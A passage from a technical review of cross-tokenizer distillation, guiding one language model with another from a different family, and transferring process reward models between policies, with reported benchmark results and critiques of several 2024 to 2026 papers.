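*Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that matching more of the text made the results worse. The experiments used three pairs of models from different families and trained the students on mathematics and code. In the basic version, the student learned only at positions where one teacher token and one student token covered exactly the same characters. The method compared the two models' probabilities over their shared vocabulary at those positions.

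Matching positions included 86% to 97% of the tokens the students wrote, although the vocabularies overlapped by only 39% to 65% of their combined size. The pair with the lowest overlap, Granite 4.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, had the highest share of matching positions. At these positions, tokens in the shared vocabulary received an average of about 99% or more of each model's probability.

Hou and colleagues then added the rest of the text. For each stretch where the tokens didn't match, they used the chain rule to compute each model's log-probability for the whole stretch and penalised the squared difference. They tried six penalty strengths on each pair, and all 18 runs ended with average accuracy 0.27 to 1.20 percentage points below that of the basic version. The weight changes from the penalty had little in common with those from the matching positions, and in one pair partly opposed them.

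Even so, the mismatched stretches may still contain something useful. At matching positions the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many alternatives, but elsewhere it learned only from the probability the teacher assigned to the text already written. Wang and colleagues kept the alternatives by assigning each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that matches the start of its text, and using the chain rule where a student token covers several teacher tokens. This covers nearly all positions, and the best version beat the strongest competing method by 3.7 to 6.6 points on average across six tests. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is unclear which would perform better with the same models and data.

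The basic version also avoided the arithmetic collapse that Sreenivas and colleagues found, even with a Qwen teacher and a Llama student. A likely reason is that Hou and colleagues rescale both models' probabilities over the shared vocabulary before comparing them, so the student's scores for unmatched numbers drop out of the calculation. GOLD's softmax pushed those scores down, which did more harm than leaving them out.

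Even a correct conversion can give a harmful signal. When Wang and colleagues used GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the share of the student's programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9% late in training, while its mathematics performance stayed stable. The cause was indentation, which some programming languages use to group instructions. A tokenizer may write the same indentation as one long token or several short ones, so the teacher's probabilities for these tokens partly reflect how its tokenizer divides spaces. Training on these probabilities made the student indent lines by the wrong amount.

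The collapse was prevented by ignoring the teacher wherever the student's token contained only spaces or tabs, which was just 3.5% of the aligned positions in code. Removing the same number of other positions at random did not prevent it. A logit offset between tokenizers could fail in the same way when the target model writes code, and setting the offset to zero at those positions would be a simple precaution.

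## Does guidance work when the two models come from different families?

Converting between tokenizers lets a guide model steer a target from another family, but the guide's preferences may not suit the target. In experiments so far, some cross-family pairs work as well as same-family pairs, while in others the target performs worse than it does without guidance. The choice of guide seems to matter more than whether the two models come from the same family.

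### A small reasoning model as the guide

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* reports the most encouraging results. Its method, ThinkLogit, uses a logit offset to transfer long reasoning. The guide is a 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 solutions from its reasoning model R1. In the main experiment, the target is the untuned Qwen2.5 32B, so both models come from the same family. The scores are average accuracies (%) over eight attempts.

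| Test | Guide alone | 32B alone | 32B with offset | 32B tuned on the same 800,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (easier competition maths) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
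| Mean | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

The offset raises the target's mean score by a relative 21.5%. This closes 30% of the gap to the directly tuned model in the last column, and 45% of the gap to s1.1, a 32B model tuned on only 1,000 examples. The guided model beats both the target and the guide on every test, though it beats the guide by only 0.4 points on AIME 2025. Measured from the guide's score instead of the target's, it captures 35% of the benefit of size, about the same as the 7B mathematics offset in *RAST*.

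An earlier version of *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* tested whether longer answers alone would explain the gain. Replacing the target's stop signal with "Wait" forced it to continue, which lengthened its AMC answers to about 8,000 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.1%. The guided model's answers were about 4,300 tokens long.

In the same tests, the method was sensitive to its settings. At half strength the guided model scored 36.6% on AMC, far below the target's score without guidance, and at one and a half times full strength it scored 41.9%. The system leaves the first 100 tokens of each answer unguided, and when guidance began at the first token instead, the score was 50.9%. Full strength, however, worked on all six benchmarks without adjustment.

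The cross-family test used the same guide to steer Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B and LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B, with tokens matched between vocabularies by edit distance. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose for all three, with the largest gain, 25.9 percentage points, for EXAONE. All three targets had already been instruction-tuned to respond to questions, so the offset must have added something else. However, the 25.9 points are measured against EXAONE alone. The steered model may not be more accurate than the guide, which beat the 32B Qwen target on three of the six tests above.

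These gains contrast with the earlier experiment, in which a Llama module attached through an approximate vocabulary map nearly halved a Qwen model's score. A likely reason is that an offset is close to zero wherever the tuned and untuned guides agree, so it usually changes a wrongly matched token's logit very little. By contrast, the Llama module added its full logits at every step, including any that the map assigned to the wrong tokens.

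### Training the guide on the target's errors

ThinkLogit-DPO trains the guide further to suit one target. Both models answer several thousand maths problems five times each. Each training pair comes from a problem that one model got right and the other got wrong, with the correct answer as the preferred one. Pairs in which the target was right teach the guide to leave correct answers alone, while those in which the guide was right teach it to correct the target's errors more strongly. The guide then trains on 10,000 of these pairs by direct preference optimisation.

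This raised the average on the four maths tests from 39.8% to 41.5%, but the code score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* attributes the fall to the training pairs, which were all about maths. That is plausible, but the science score rose slightly without any science pairs. The fall could also be chance, since 1.7 points is only three or four of the 200 coding problems.

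Training can easily make a guide worse. On AMC, training on the mixture of pairs raised the guided score from 62.2% to 63.7%, but using only the pairs in which the guide was right lowered it to 57.2%, and using only those in which the target was right lowered it to 51.9%. In three other runs, the guide imitated correct answers from itself, the target or R1, and the guided scores ranged from 44.7% to 60.9%. Imitating its own answers or the target's improved the guide's reasoning when it worked alone but made it less effective at guiding the target.

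### Passing words instead of scores

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) avoids the vocabulary problem by having the guide supply whole words. The target writes alone until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The guide then reads the text so far and drafts a short continuation. The system keeps the first word of the draft, and the target continues. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the system keeps the whole draft and stops.

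The method relies on untuned models having low confidence where tuning would change their output. Fei and colleagues looked for positions where a tuned model's first choice was not among the untuned model's top three. The untuned model's confidence was below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, compared with only 11% of all positions. In most tests, the guide supplied about 10% of the final text, largely formatting and phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step".

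Whole words also worked better than tokens when both models came from the same family. If the guide supplied only the token "Sure", Llama 2 often completed it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

Fei and colleagues tested guidance between families by using two older or smaller chat models to guide the untuned Gemma 2 27B. The table also includes their result for a guide from Gemma's own family.

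| Guide | GSM8K: guide alone | GSM8K: pair | MMLU: guide alone | MMLU: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.7 | – | 17.7 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

The directly tuned Gemma 2 27B scores 85.4% on GSM8K and 75.1% on MMLU. The Llama guide closes 74% of the gap on GSM8K and 86% on MMLU, where it does as well as Gemma's own small model. So an old guide can improve a newer base model, but part of the gain comes from getting the target to answer the question, as with the untuned Llama 2 models.

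The Llama 3 results show a limit of the method. The untuned 70B model scored 68.5% on GSM8K when guided by Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the 8B guide scored 73.3% by itself. Fei and colleagues point out that Meta's tuning of Llama 3 also strengthened its maths, coding and reasoning. A guide that supplies one word in ten can pass on a way of answering, but the untuned target still does most of the reasoning. As tuning adds more skill, this kind of guidance recovers a smaller share of it.

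### Same target, different guides

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging more widely, with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks. Small tuned models of 1B to 1.7B parameters guided untuned models of 8B or 9B. The guides can be compared directly by accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Guide | Llama 3.1 8B as target | Gemma 2 9B as target |
|---|---|---|
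| None | 11% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27% | 54% |
| (Target tuned directly) | 87% | 86% |

The Llama and Gemma guides are interchangeable here, and neither does better with a target from its own family. The Qwen guide is the weakest for both targets. It also made the untuned Qwen target worse on all six benchmarks.

Gan and colleagues found that pairs with more guidance tended to do worse. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks, and performance generally suffered once the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. They suggest that errors cascade. If the guide writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign, the target has to continue from a confusing line, so its confidence drops again, which triggers more guidance.

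That may happen, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Three of the nine pairs used the Qwen guide, which intervened often and did badly, so the pattern may largely reflect one poor guide. In Fei and colleagues' tests, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the amount of guidance but had little effect on accuracy.

Capping guidance did not help either. Gan and colleagues rejected all suggestions once the guide had supplied 15% of the tokens, and accuracy fell for all four cross-family pairs they tested. It fell from 67% to 58% with the Llama guide and Gemma target, although the guide normally supplied only about 10% of that pair's tokens. Guidance often comes at the start of an answer, where a few words make up a large share of the text so far, so the cap may have cut off the guide while it was still setting up the solution.

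Their own remedy, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities wherever the target is unsure:

blend = *w* × guide's probability + (1 − *w*) × target's probability,

*w* = guide's top probability / (guide's top + target's top) + 0.1 × target's probability for the guide's favourite token.

The system caps *w* at 1 and writes the token with the highest blended probability. Suppose the bank's target gives "Hey" 0.35 and "Thanks" 0.10, while the guide gives "Thanks" 0.30 and "Hey" 0.25. Nudging would insert "Thanks". BlendIn sets *w* to 0.47, which gives "Hey" 0.30 and "Thanks" 0.19, so the target's word stays. But if the guide gave "Thanks" 0.90, "Thanks" would win easily even if it were the wrong word, because the formula measures the guide's confidence, which can be very high even in a bad guide.

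The published gains of up to 50% come from samples of 100 prompts. The 50% gain is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on XSTest, a safety test, and the largest gain on GSM8K is from 27 correct answers to 31. On the full test sets, GSM8K accuracy was the same with BlendIn as with Nudging for each of the three model pairs that Gan and colleagues checked, and no other score rose by more than 0.02.

The XSTest results are also hard to trust. With Nudging, the Llama guide and Gemma target score 0.10 on the sample and 0.90 on the full set, a difference far too large to be sampling error.

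### When the target already knows what to do

The targets so far were mostly untuned models with a lot of room to improve. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) used BlendIn to guide models already tuned for one subject, including Mathstral, a 7B maths model from Mistral. It scored GSM8K answers by the last number in the text.

| Guide | Answers continued past a stop signal | Right answer present but not last | Accuracy |
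|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same family) | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.4% | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

Mathstral normally gives its answer and stops. A general chat model tends to add more text after the answer, and the blend often does the same. With the Qwen guide, 84.8% of the wrong answers contained the right number earlier in the text. A human reader might still find that number, but a program that reads the last number would miss it.

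Gan and colleagues' results for other subjects don't fully support their conclusion that guides from the same family are more predictable. For a medical model built on Gemma, the Gemma guide overrode stop signals in 18.5% of answers, whereas the Mistral and Qwen guides never did. The accuracy results are more informative. All four guides lowered Mathstral's accuracy, three of them by nearly the same amount, including two from other families.

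### Steering through hidden states

Gan and colleagues developed CREST to avoid changing the stop signal. It works on the target model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token before its output layer turns them into logits.

CREST first runs 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts through both models. It finds the layer where the guide's hidden states differ most between the two sets, then fits a matrix that converts the guide's states into the target's. For each new question, the target writes a short opening, and CREST compares the opening's hidden state with those from earlier safe and unsafe openings. If the opening looks safe, the target continues unaided. Otherwise, CREST takes the guide's hidden state for the question with a safety instruction in front and subtracts the guide's hidden state for the target's opening. It converts the difference with the matrix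 and adds the result to the target's hidden states for the next 50 tokens.

No words or token probabilities pass between the models, so their tokenizers do not have to match. The guide runs at most twice per question. Answers take 1.3 times as long as without guidance, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7 times for Nudging.

With a Llama guide, the share of insecure programs from a Qwen coding model fell from 18% to 14%, about 14 fewer out of 351. Mathstral's rate of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%, and the medical model stayed at 99%. Scores on coding, maths and medical questions changed by at most one point. The improvements are small and depend somewhat on the guide. With Gemma as the guide, Mathstral's rate of safe responses fell to 91%.

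The matrix is also a rough fit. Converting between a Llama 8B model and a Qwen 7B model takes about 15 million entries, too many for 100 prompts to determine. The conversion can only be reliable for differences that appear in those prompts, such as safe versus unsafe. That may be enough for a single preference about safety, but it would not transfer everything the guide learned from tuning.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted a similar linear map on 4,000 examples, which gave about 1.5 million matched tokens for one pair of models. One model computed its final hidden state from the text, and the map converted that state for a second model's output layer, which predicted the next token. This replaces almost all of the second model, so it tests how compatible the two models are and doesn't combine their abilities.

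Some pairs produced coherent text. Two language models used as judges scored answers from pairs of Qwen and Llama 3 models with at least 4B parameters at 3.9 to 4.5 out of 10, compared with about 7 for large models on their own. The map worked only from the last one or two layers. From layers up to three-quarters of the way through the network, accuracy on MMLU was zero. The models therefore share a way of representing the next token, but these results give no evidence that they share the reasoning behind it.

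The size of the model doing the reading mattered a lot. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 1.8 when paired with the output layer of Llama 3 8B, even though they share a tokenizer. Small guides succeed in Nudging because the large target still writes most of the answer.

### Why tokenizers mattered in only one study

Among 23 pairs of larger models, Gorbett and Jana found a correlation of 0.90 between tokenizer compatibility and text quality. Yet Gan and colleagues found no significant link between vocabulary overlap and performance in their study of Nudging.

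Gorbett and Jana measured how often two tokenizers cut the same text in the same places, while Gan and colleagues measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the target's 50 most likely tokens. The second measure depends on what the models predict as well as on how they split text.

The methods also handle tokens differently. Nudging passes the guide's word as text, which the target splits into its own tokens. Mapping hidden states has no such step. Just before the year in the bank's letter, for example, the source's hidden state predicts the single token "2026", which the target can write only as "202" and then "6". A fixed linear map has to turn that state into one that predicts "202", and similar mismatches occur throughout the text.

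Qwen and Llama 3 therefore rank above Gemma and Llama 3 for hidden-state transfer but below them for guidance. The Qwen and Llama 3 tokenizers split text the same way 92.5% of the time, and hidden states transfer well between the two families, but the Qwen guide raised Llama's GSM8K score only to 27%. The Gemma and Llama 3 tokenizers match only 23% of the time, a level at which every hidden-state transfer failed, yet the Gemma guide raised Llama's score to 59%.

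Gan and colleagues' result is also weaker than it sounds. With nine pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect of overlap could easily have gone unnoticed. Even a perfect tokenizer match would not guarantee a good result. Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 14B agree on 67% of tokens in both directions of transfer, but Gorbett and Jana's judges scored the answers 4.1 in one direction and 1.9 in the other.

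### Choosing a pair

Guidance works best when the target has knowledge it doesn't use well and the guide supplies the missing behavior. An untuned Gemma can do arithmetic but rarely writes out the steps, and even an old Llama chat model can get it to. Mathstral already writes out its steps and stops at the right point, so a general guide adds little and can do harm. With Llama 3, the small guide has learned skills that its untuned target lacks, and it performs better alone than when guiding that target.

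The poor results with Qwen guides probably stem more from the particular models than from the family. The guides that did badly were Qwen3 models, which can write long reasoning before they answer. This may explain why they intervened so often and kept writing after the answer. ThinkLogit's guide was also a Qwen model that reasoned at length, but ThinkLogit was meant to transfer that long reasoning. Its offset also subtracts the untuned guide's predictions, which removes many behaviors unrelated to tuning, whereas Nudging and BlendIn transfer the guide's other behaviors along with its preferences. This explanation remains a guess because no study has compared an offset with Nudging using the same Qwen3 guide.

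Almost all the cross-family results here measure accuracy or safety, so they provide little evidence on whether a guide can steer a model from another family toward subtler preferences, such as tone or level of detail.

Since neither family nor vocabulary overlap predicts the outcome, a developer has to test the actual pair and compare it with the target alone and the guide alone. The test should also record how often the guide intervenes and whether answers end where they should. A trial on 100 prompts has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Such a trial is large enough to reject the Qwen3 guide for Llama, but too small to choose between Llama and Gemma guides or to detect an improvement as small as BlendIn's.

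## Can a reward model judge answers and reasoning steps written by another model?

A reward model can often choose well among finished answers from a model it has never scored before. Single reasoning steps are harder to judge because the answer is unfinished, and whether it ends up correct may depend on which model completes it. A reward model's score for a step can therefore be accurate for its source model and wrong for the target model, even when both have written the same text so far.

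### One step, two success rates

Many process reward models learn from how often the source model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step, so they in effect estimate the source model's value function.

Suppose a maths problem allows two first steps, both of them correct.

| First step | Source then succeeds | Target then succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 90% |
| Easy | 60% | 70% |

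Even with unlimited training data from the source, the module scores the hard step 0.2 and the easy step 0.6. It therefore picks the easy step for the target, which then succeeds 70% of the time instead of the 90% it would reach with the hard step.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a score into two parts:

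score − target's success rate = (score − source's success rate) + (source's success rate − target's success rate).

In the example, the module is accurate about the source model, so all of its error comes from the change of model. The error is −0.7 for the hard step and −0.1 for the easy one, and the module picks the wrong step because these errors differ. If the target were 30 points better than the source after either step, both scores would be too low, but the module would still pick the right step.

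*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) says the likely reason for one disappointing result is that the training labels came from a weak Mistral model. The module probably gave low scores to good steps from which Mistral could not finish the solution. In another test, a module trained on a weaker model's data still helped a stronger policy choose among finished solutions, although some wrong solutions also earned high scores.

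### New problems and new models

When a module does badly on a new target, the cause may be unfamiliar problems rather than the target itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes questions harder than those in training from steps that differ because another model wrote them. Both can affect a reward model that scores whole answers, but a change in which model finishes the answer does not.

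The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports measurements on finished answers. In one experiment, a reward model's accuracy was 72.3% on familiar data, 70.3% when the prompts were in other languages, and 65.7% when some words in the answers were replaced with random ones. Random words are a crude substitute for another model's style. In a more relevant experiment, a new policy wrote the answers, and the accuracy of implicit rewards fell by up to 7%, more than that of ordinary reward models.

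For unfinished answers, Qiao and colleagues tested the two kinds of shift separately. They trained a process reward model on solutions to problems with images, leaving out one set of geometry problems. When the policy stayed the same, the reward model's errors were centred on zero for familiar problems but were much larger for the omitted geometry problems. They then had a weaker model with 2 billion parameters finish each solution 16 times, and compared its success rate with the reward model's scores. The scores were too high on average, even on a familiar type of problem.

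The overestimate was larger on MathVision, a set of unfamiliar problems, but there the weak model also wrote the beginnings of the solutions. Because that test changed the problems, the opening text and the finisher all at once, the result on familiar problems is better evidence that changing the finisher alone can make a module overestimate.

### Seven modules, two policies

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison, testing seven process reward models on competition mathematics.

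| Module | Built from | Trained on solutions by |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, tuned for maths |
| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B, tuned for maths |
| RLHFlow DeepSeek 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DeepSeek Math 7B |
| Skywork 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | Llama 2, tuned for maths, and Qwen2-Math |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM 7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math |

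The two main policies were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and no module had trained on solutions by either. Liu, Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with beam search, in which the module selects among candidates after every step. With a budget of 64, the policy writes 64 candidate steps, the module keeps the 16 it scores highest, and the policy writes four continuations of each. The baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no module.

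With the Llama policy, search improved steadily with a larger budget when guided by a Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math module, but did worse than majority voting when guided by Math-Shepherd or either RLHFlow module. Results were similar for the Qwen policy, except that the small Skywork module also did poorly. With the weaker modules, best-of-N usually did better than search.

Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to unfamiliar policies. That is probably part of the explanation, but all seven modules faced an unfamiliar policy and some did well. The RLHFlow modules came from the same Llama model they failed to guide, so sharing a base model with the policy didn't help much. Modules that were better at finding errors in a separate test also guided search better. Without a module trained on the Llama policy's own solutions, the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from the change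 of policy and how much from weak modules.

The training labels may explain some of the difference. For the Qwen2.5-Math modules, a language model checked the steps and removed wrong ones that had been labeled positive. A step's correctness doesn't depend on which model finishes the solution, so this check may also have made the scores more portable.

A good module from elsewhere can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B solved 49.8% of the MATH-500 problems with a single answer and 66.4% with majority voting. It solved 80.6% with the module and search method that Liu, Gao and colleagues selected for it.

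The best module may still differ between policies. The survey tested six process reward models with two policies, and their relative performance changed with the policy. Skywork 7B was average at finding errors on a standard benchmark but came first in four of the six tests of choosing answers or guiding search.

### Why choosing every step is riskier

In best-of-N, the policy finishes all its answers before the module scores them, so one bad score affects one answer. In a search, the policy continues from the steps the module selects. If the module overrates a wrong step, the policy writes several continuations of it, and the search may discard the correct alternatives.

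Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each one the module has a 95% chance of keeping a path that leads to the right answer. If the policy can't recover from a bad choice, the search succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. As in token-by-token steering, one bad choice can also make another bad choice more likely.

Best-of-N has another advantage in the example of the hard and easy steps. If the target takes the hard step half the time, at least one of eight finished answers will almost certainly use it. No model has to continue a finished answer, so its value depends only on whether it is correct. A search guided by the source's success rates would have discarded the hard step at the start.

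This advantage depends on how the system combines step scores into a score for the whole answer. Using the last step's score avoids the problem, but using the lowest score does not, because the 0.2 for the hard step still counts against a correct answer.

Liu, Gao and colleagues found that accuracy with Skywork 7B depended on the rule used to choose an answer from its scores. Picking the solution whose lowest step score was highest gave 83.0% accuracy on MATH-500. Adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer gave 86.6%, close to the 86.8% from majority voting. With the 7B Qwen2.5-Math module, every rule gave between 87.4% and 87.8%.

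Splitting the search into independent branches can also partly help, because an overrated step can then take over only its own branch. Step-by-step selection may be unnecessary for large policies. Among Qwen2.5 policies from 0.5B to 72B, search worked better than best-of-N for the small ones, but best-of-N worked better for the large ones.

### A preference for familiar step lengths

Modules can also favour steps of the length they saw in training. The two RLHFlow modules are a good example because they share a base model but were trained on solutions from different models.

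| Average length in tokens | Mistral's solutions | DeepSeek's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 236.9 | 333.1 |
| One step | 46.6 | 58.4 |

With the same policy and budget, search guided by the DeepSeek-trained module used nearly twice as many tokens. DeepSeek's solutions in the training data were only 41% longer, so repeated selection may have amplified the difference. The two sets of solutions could also differ in other ways, so length is a likely but unproven cause.

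One problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The search with the Mistral-trained module took 890 tokens and ended at 660, which contains the disallowed digit 6. The search with the DeepSeek-trained module took 2,419 tokens and reached the correct answer, 2220. The final lines of both searches scored 0.81.

In another case, two solutions to a puzzle about gold coins both reached the correct answer, 203. The final step of one was 31 tokens long and scored 0.68, while the final step of the other was 283 tokens long and scored 0.12. Liu, Gao and colleagues also found such biases on familiar kinds of problems, so a new policy makes them worse but isn't their only cause.

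According to the survey, Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps than Qwen models. This is partly due to the prompts, since Liu, Gao and colleagues asked the Llama models for headed steps with brief explanations but told the Qwen models only to reason step by step. A developer could therefore try prompting the target model to write steps like those in the module's training data. This would take almost no effort, but it might also change how well the target model reasons.

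### Recalibrating the scores

A more direct remedy is to measure how often the target model finishes successfully and adjust the module to match that rate. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, did this for six target models, using the 7B Qwen2.5-Math module. The table gives the mean squared difference between the module's score and the target model's actual success rate, before and after the adjustment.

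| Policy | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek R1-Llama 8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1-Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |

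Most of the error was overestimation. On MATH-500, more accurate policies always had smaller original errors, regardless of model family. On the harder AIME problems, however, the weakest policy, the 1B model, had the smallest error, which doesn't fit Park and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is worse for weaker models. Perhaps its mistakes there were so obvious that the module gave them low scores.

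To adjust the module, Park and colleagues took 500 training problems, had each policy write solutions, and let it continue from every step several times. They then retrained only the module's output layer, which now gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of the success rate. For a low estimate set at the 10% level, the loss is

loss = 0.1 × (amount too low) + 0.9 × (amount too high),

so an overestimate costs nine times as much as an equal underestimate. Simpler methods that rescale every score in the same way worked less well, especially on AIME.

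Accurate estimates of the success rate help a system decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes log(0.01) / log(1 − *p*) attempts, rounded up. That is 6 attempts when *p* is 0.6 and 21 when it is 0.2. With the original scores, the system sampled only about one answer per problem from Llama 3.2 1B and got 22.8% on MATH-500. With the adjusted scores, it got 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from always sampling 64 answers, and used 64% as many samples.

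It is less clear whether recalibration improves the module's choices. Rescaling all scores in the same way can't change their order, so the hard step would still score below the easy one. Retraining the output layer on the target's completions could reverse that order, but Park and colleagues still used the original module to choose the answer in this best-of-N test. Recalibrating for a new target also requires completions from that target.

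Qiao and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need them. They train several reward models, give more weight to those that are reliable on similar problems, and then multiply each weight by exp(−score/β), so that lower scores count more. They report more accurate scores and better answers on problems with images. The correction suits a module trained on a strong model and applied to a weaker one. If the target is stronger than the source, as in the example, it would lower scores that are already too low.

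### Telling the module who is writing

A module could instead take information about the policy as an input. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a generative critic, a value function that reasons in words before giving a score from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt contains the policy's size and average success rate, along with an instruction to judge the policy's ability from the solution so far.

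They first tested GPT-5 in this role, without training, on unfinished solutions by Qwen3 8B Base. The mean squared error of its predictions was 0.164 without the information about the policy and 0.129 with it. An 8B critic trained on the policy's results had an error of 0.051. Being good at mathematics is evidently not enough to predict how often a particular model will succeed.

The trained critic also picked the most promising of eight possible continuations more often than an ordinary value function did, 33% of the time compared with 20%, where chance would give 12.5%. Even a critic trained on the right policy usually misses the best continuation, though the one it picks may be nearly as good.

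Generative critics were also more accurate on new problems. On AIME 2024, their error was 0.025, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary value function, and the improvement was similar on science questions. But every test used the same policy, so these results don't show that the critic would work for a different model.

The same caution applies to generative reward models, which write a critique before judging a finished answer. In the comparisons the survey collected, they were more accurate than ordinary reward models with the same base, by 2 to 8 percentage points on familiar tasks and 3 to 9 on unfamiliar ones. This suggests they judge better in general, with little sign of a special advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

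The module in *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reads 256 earlier questions, each marked with whether the policy got it right, then predicts the policy's success on a new question. Given another policy's results, it adapts to that policy without retraining. On questions absent from training, the module ranked a question the policy could solve above one the policy couldn't about 70% of the time, compared with 51% to 56% for an ordinary value function. However, it predicts success only before the policy starts writing, so it can choose which model should answer but can't guide the reasoning steps.

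Training on several policies also helps. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) use an AI agent's actions and their results to predict whether its attempt at a task will succeed. They used attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-5 mini, and measured how often the module ranked a successful attempt above a failed one.

| Policies in training | Average ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
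| Only the policy in the test | 86% |
| One other policy | 79% |
| Both other policies | 84% |

Training the module on outputs from a second policy recovers most of the performance it loses when the target model's outputs are missing from its training data. For each task, the module also compared new attempts with four labeled successes and four labeled failures. Transfer is likely to be weaker without such examples.

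### Guiding whole passages

Value functions can also steer ordinary writing. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, combine one with a logit offset. The offset adjusts each token, and after every few tokens the value function scores several candidate passages and keeps the best. To train the value function, they minimise

loss = ½ × sum over unfinished versions of (predicted value − reward of the finished answer)².

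The finished answers come from an existing preference dataset, so the module, a value function, learns how well a partial answer tends to turn out when whoever wrote that dataset's answers finishes it. It supplies the forecast of the target model's continuation that an offset lacks, but only to the extent that the target writes like them.

When small GPT-2 models guided larger ones, the value function was more useful for ranking passages, while the offset was more useful for adjusting tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, guiding Mistral 7B Instruct with a pair of existing 7B models and a value function raised its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.5% to 26.5%. The same guidance raised the larger Mixtral 8x7B's win rate from 25.6% to 33.8%.

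These gains come from the offset and the value function together, so they don't show how well the value function transfers by itself. They also concern general preferences, where changing the model that finishes the response may matter less than it does in mathematics. For example, a polite opening to a letter is useful whichever model writes the rest.

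## Can a reward model built on one model be used to train a different one?

A reward model built on one model can be used to train a different one in some experiments, but in others the target model barely improves. Training is more demanding than choosing among finished answers because the target's answers change in response to the reward model's scores. The clearest failures come from reinforcement learning with reward models no larger than the target. The successes used either a single round of simpler training or a reward model several times the target's size.

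### Good at choosing, poor at training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the two uses directly in *RewardBench 2*. They wanted to know whether a reward model's score on their benchmark predicts how useful the reward model will be. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, nearly all with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to select better answers in best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on examples but not yet on preferences, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

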